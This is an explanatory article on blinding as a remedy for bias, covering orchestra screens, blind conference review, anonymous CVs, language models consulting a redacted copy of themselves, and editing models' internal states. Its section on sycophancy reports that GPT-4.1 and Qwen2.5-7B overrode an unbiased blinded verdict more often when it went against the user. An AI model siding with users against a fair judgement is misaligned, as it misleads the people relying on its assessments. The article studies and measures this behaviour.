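| Stage | Women, screen | Women, no screen | Men, screen | Men, no screen |
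|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary with no semi-final | 28.6% | 19.3% | 20.2% | 22.5% |
| Preliminary before a semi-final | 20.0% | 13.3% | 8.3% | 0% |
| Semi-final | 38.5% | 56.8% | 36.8% | 29.5% |
| Final | 23.5% | 8.7% | 0% | 13.3% |
| Hired, out of all who auditioned | 2.7% | 1.7% | 2.6% | 2.7% |

The statistician Andrew Gelman could not work out where the 50% figure came from, according to The Jakarta Post's *Can blind auditions help women succeed* (2019). Goldin replied that it came from looking only at cases that involved the same people. The figure probably comes from the first row, where 28.6% is 48% more than 19.3%. The severalfold increase in the final round is based on four successes in 17 attempts with a screen and two in 23 without.

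In the semi-finals, women did worse behind the screen. Goldin and Rouse suggest that committees who could see the candidates may have deliberately advanced women at this stage. If so, the screen removed a preference for women in the semi-finals and a preference for men in other rounds.

Most of these differences could be due to chance. After adjusting for the year and other factors, Goldin and Rouse estimated that the screen helped women by 11 percentage points in the first kind of preliminary, with a standard error of nearly 7. For being hired, the estimate was about one point, with a slightly larger standard error. The blog post *Orchestrating false beliefs about gender discrimination* points out that only one result in the main analysis has a *p*-value below 0.05. Correcting for the eight or more tests in that analysis raises that value from 0.042 to about 0.33.

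Goldin and Rouse acknowledged that some of their estimates failed the usual tests, and relied on the evidence as a whole. Fang and O'Flaherty (2020), in *Orchestrating Even More Impartiality*, extended the study and found that orchestras also hired more Asian musicians after introducing screens. The data are too noisy to show the size of the screen's effect, or even its direction in some rounds, but as The Jakarta Post notes, this does not prove that the screen had no effect.

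### Blind papers and anonymous CVs

A better test has different people judge the same work with and without the author's name. *What Do Blind Evaluations Reveal* (Uchida, 2025) reports such a test at a neuroscience conference. The 245 reviewers were randomly assigned to see the authors' names or not, and each of the 657 submissions went to two reviewers from each group. They scored a short description and a two-page summary rather than a full paper.

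Reviewers who saw the names scored students' papers almost 0.25 standard deviations lower than other papers. Blind review cut this gap by more than 60%, and the gap between authors from top-ranked institutions and others by about 30%. Deciding acceptances from the blind reviewers' scores alone would have nearly closed the 12% gap in acceptances between students and others. The results were too uncertain to show whether blind review changed the gap between men and women.

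Hiding the names did not make the reviewers worse at finding good papers. Five years later, Uchida compared the papers each kind of review would have selected, and could rule out an average difference of more than about five citations. The names could have helped reviewers judge a brief summary, since an author's past work is some evidence of how good the next paper will be. But Uchida's analysis suggests that reviewers partly misused the names by underrating students' papers. They also seem to have used them for other purposes, such as choosing people they expected to give good talks.

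Anonymity can also hurt the people it is meant to protect. In an experiment, the French public employment service randomly sent employers who had volunteered either ordinary or anonymous CVs. Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon (2015), in *Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés*, found that these employers were less likely to interview and hire minority candidates when the CVs were anonymous.

One explanation is that employers who volunteer for such a scheme may already treat minority candidates unusually well, which leaves little discrimination for anonymity to remove. The other is that a name can lead employers to excuse weaknesses in a CV. An employer may be more forgiving of a gap in someone's work history if the name suggests that the person has faced discrimination, and anonymity removes that reason for leniency.

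The random assignment makes this good evidence about the employers who took part, but it provides little evidence about those who declined. The study also shows why the blinded baseline isn't necessarily the fairest judgement.

### A model that consults a blinded copy

A person who has read a name cannot send for a copy of themselves who hasn't. A model can, and Christian and Mazor built a tool for the purpose. Self-blinding with this tool has four steps:

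1. The model receives the full prompt, including the person's race and gender.
2. It writes a version without them and submits this through the tool.
3. A fresh copy of the same model, with no access to the original conversation, answers the redacted version.
4. The first model reads the copy's answer and gives its own.

The tool's description said only that it let the model test how it would respond to an input without the previous context. It did not mention bias, and the models had to decide for themselves when to use it:

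| Prompt | Qwen2.5-7B called a copy | GPT-4.1 called a copy |
|---|---|---|
| No race or gender given | 0% | 1% |
| Race and gender, no instruction | 0% | 3% |
| Do not discriminate | 1% | 0% |
| Ignore race and gender | 30% | 24% |
| What would you have decided if you didn't know? | 8% | 35% |

The models used the tool mostly when a request called for it, but they usually answered even those requests without it. When told only not to discriminate, they almost never used it.

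Their redactions were also incomplete. Under the last two instructions, GPT-4.1 never stated the person's race or gender to its copy, but it left in gendered pronouns in 33% and 18% of cases. Qwen left them in 78% and 65% of cases, and occasionally stated the race or gender outright. Sometimes a model sent the description without the question, as if the copy could read the earlier conversation.

Multiplying these rates together shows that the whole procedure seldom worked unaided. GPT-4.1 called a copy and kept gendered pronouns out in about 16% of cases when told to ignore race and gender, and in 29% when asked what it would have decided without knowing them. For Qwen, the figures were about 7% and 3%. Newer models use tools far more routinely and might do better, but Christian and Mazor did not test them.

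To find out what a model does with a properly blinded answer, the researchers did the first three steps themselves, writing the redaction and putting the copy's answer into the conversation. They tried both "yes" and "no", then weighted the results by how likely the copy was to give each answer.

Both models gave the same answer as their copies in the great majority of cases. Their answers were closer to the blinded ones than with no instruction, whereas every instruction without a copy had moved them farther away. Race and gender no longer had a detectable effect. This is the strongest result for any remedy in the experiment, but it applies to a procedure in which a person ensures that the copy is called and the information is redacted.

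In that case, the first model's final step may be unnecessary. Software could remove the details before any model sees them, or pass on the copy's answer directly. Christian and Mazor also suggest redacting the conversation and letting the model continue, so that it becomes the blinded copy. Letting the model decide what to ignore is most useful when nobody knows that in advance. This approach requires an extra call and makes the user wait longer, but it leaves a record of exactly what the copy was asked.

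### When a model overrides its copy

Self-blinding worked less well for sycophancy. In disputes between the user and someone else, the models used the tool poorly when left to themselves. Qwen almost never called a copy of itself. GPT-4.1 did so in roughly 20% to 70% of cases, most often when it had no instruction to ignore anything, but it often gave the copy too little information to judge the dispute.

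Christian and Mazor again supplied correct redactions, replacing "my side" and "their side" with random letters such as "Person D's side". The models usually accepted the copy's verdict, but more often when it favoured the user:

| | Copy sided with the user | Copy sided against the user |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B accepted the verdict | 94% | 89% |
| GPT-4.1 accepted the verdict | 83% | 76% |

The paper gives Qwen's overall rate as 85%, which is lower than both of the table figures it averages, so at least one of the three numbers must be wrong. The difference between the columns was statistically significant under most instructions. Using a copy left both models somewhat sycophantic, though much less so than instructions without a copy did.

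Christian and Mazor conclude that the models were sometimes knowingly sycophantic. The models were told to set the user's identity aside and were given an unbiased verdict, but they still rejected it more often when it was unwelcome to the user. A failure to work out the blinded answer can't explain this, because the answer was in the prompt.

But the prompt also included the original dispute, which still showed which side was the user's. The same bias the models had before they had a copy could have continued alongside the copy's verdict. We would get GPT-4.1's two rates if the verdict moved the log-odds by about 1.37 in its own direction and the user's identity moved them by about 0.22 towards the user. The model could produce these rates without recognising its bias and choosing to keep it.

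People also accept welcome advice more readily than unwelcome advice without realising it. The models answered in one word, so they gave no reasoning that might have revealed that they were siding with the user. If a model wrote that the copy's verdict was fair, then rejected it to please the user, that would be much better evidence of knowing bias. The experiment does show that information can keep its influence even when the blinded answer is available, so a model that has seen the information should not make the final decision.

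### Editing what a model represents

Another approach is to leave the prompt unchanged and remove the information from the model's internal state. Each layer of the model represents each token as a long list of numbers. If researchers can find the part of these numbers that represents race, they can change it before it affects the decision.

Nguyen and Tan looked for this part in Gemma 2B, one of the small models that fairness instructions had made stricter or more biased. They searched for a set of dimensions that they could copy from one applicant's state into another's, so that the decision would change as if the second applicant had the first one's name. The best set for university admissions predicted the new decision correctly 85% of the time. They then either replaced these dimensions with their average across applicants of all races, or deleted them:

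| Gemma's task | Edit | Bias score before | Bias score after | Change in acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions | Average | 13.54 | 5.75 | +5 points |
| Admissions | Delete | 13.54 | 2.60 | +8 points |
| Hiring | Average | 8.55 | 5.31 | +2 points |
| Hiring | Delete | 8.55 | 0.00 | −64 points |

Averaging only partly corrected the bias, leaving an *r* of 0.42 in admissions and 0.62 in hiring, but it kept the acceptance rate fairly steady, which the instructions did not. Deleting the dimensions worked better in admissions but made the model reject every job applicant. In Llama 3.2 3B, averaging reduced bias by 32% in admissions but failed in hiring.

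The edit did not transfer reliably to other prompts. Averaging the dimensions from the admissions task reduced bias in hiring by 63%. But when the admissions profiles were formatted as a bulleted list, averaging them cut the acceptance rate from about 41% to 4%. When the profile stated the applicant's race, averaging them reduced bias no better than averaging everything in that layer.

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had more success with larger models. They first showed how easily instructions fail. With simple prompts and an instruction against bias, the models treated Black and white candidates almost equally. When the prompts also included details of a real company, such as its name, location and culture, Mistral Small 24B's gap in favour of Black candidates grew from 2 to 11 percentage points despite the same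 instruction. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points.

For their edit, they averaged a model's internal states for each group and took the difference, which gives a direction for race and another for gender. They then moved every state to the midpoint between the groups:

**v**′ = **v** − (**v** · **u** − *b*) **u**

Here **v** is the original state, **u** is the direction, with length 1, and *b* is the midpoint. If states for men average 3 along the gender direction and states for women average 1, the edit sets both to 2 and leaves the rest of each state unchanged. The researchers applied it at every layer and every token, whereas Nguyen and Tan edited one layer at the last token.

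The edit reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every case, and usually below 1. The directions came from Tamkin and colleagues' invented scenarios but worked on real CVs, so they transferred much better than Nguyen and Tan's. The edit also lowered accuracy on a general knowledge test, by 0.1 points in Mistral Small 24B and 3.7 points in Gemma-3 12B.

These results measure only gaps between groups. Karvonen and Marks also found that the edit changed the average acceptance rate by no more than 1.8 points in settings without bias, but they did not compare each decision with its blinded version. The method also requires access to a model's internal states, which customers of closed models do not normally have.

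Removing one bias may worsen others. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation* (2025) tested four techniques for reducing bias after training and reports that targeted fixes can worsen biases they do not target. Its hypothesis was that a model's concepts are too entangled to change one in isolation, so a fix aimed at gender, for example, might alter how the model treats religion. Shan and Mueller (2026), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, found that removing certain internal features increased overall bias in tasks about education. They attribute demographic bias to mechanisms that differ between tasks, which would also explain why Nguyen and Tan's edit failed on some prompts.

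### Clues that remain

Removing names and pronouns from a CV still leaves many clues to a person's race or gender. An orchestra audition can hide nearly all such clues, because each candidate plays the same short excerpts behind a screen for only five to ten minutes. Goldin and Rouse report that committee members who tried to guess who was playing were usually wrong.

Karvonen and Marks added one line to anonymous CVs, saying that the applicant belonged to a college's alumni network. Some versions named a historically Black college, Howard University or Morehouse College, and others named Georgetown or Emory. The models favoured applicants from the historically Black colleges. A college can suggest things other than race, but editing the race direction mostly removed the preference, which suggests that the models had inferred race from the college.

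An employer could also delete the college, work history, languages and voluntary work, but these may be relevant to the job. Removing more information leaves less to judge an applicant by, and makes the decision depend more on whatever remains. Editing the model's internal state can in principle avoid this trade-off, because it leaves the college in the prompt and removes only what the model infers about race.

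Self-blinding also carries a risk of bias because the model that writes the redaction knows what it is hiding. It might describe one applicant's experience as "solid" and another's as "impressive" without mentioning gender. The first model's bias would then reach the copy, even though the copy doesn't know the applicant's gender. Christian and Mazor counted pronouns and explicit mentions, which would not detect this bias. Their own redactions came from fixed templates, which prevented it.

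### Knowledge that no redaction can reach

Self-blinding can't hide what a model learned in training, such as an election result, because a fresh copy of the model has the same weights. To keep this knowledge out, developers have to train a model without it.

In 2025, Songrun He, Linying Lv, Asaf Manela and Jimmy Wu trained two series of language models, ChronoBERT and ChronoGPT, in which each model learned only from text available by a certain date. They used the models to predict the next day's share prices from news stories. Trading on these predictions earned about as much, relative to the risk, as trading on those of a much larger Llama model. They concluded that knowledge of later events had given Llama only a modest advantage.

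That conclusion may not extend to elections and wars. A model is unlikely to have memorized how one company's shares moved on a given day, but Li and colleagues found that instructions to forget worked worst for politics and geopolitics.

Training by date is expensive, since every new cutoff requires another model, and an early cutoff leaves less text to learn from. Dates can also be wrong. A web page from 2015 may contain a paragraph added in 2020. Even with perfect dates, the cutoff removes everything that came later, not just the one election a researcher wants to exclude. Researchers can use the resulting model to see what a forecaster without later knowledge would predict, but not exactly what the original model would have said, because the two models differ in skill as well as knowledge.
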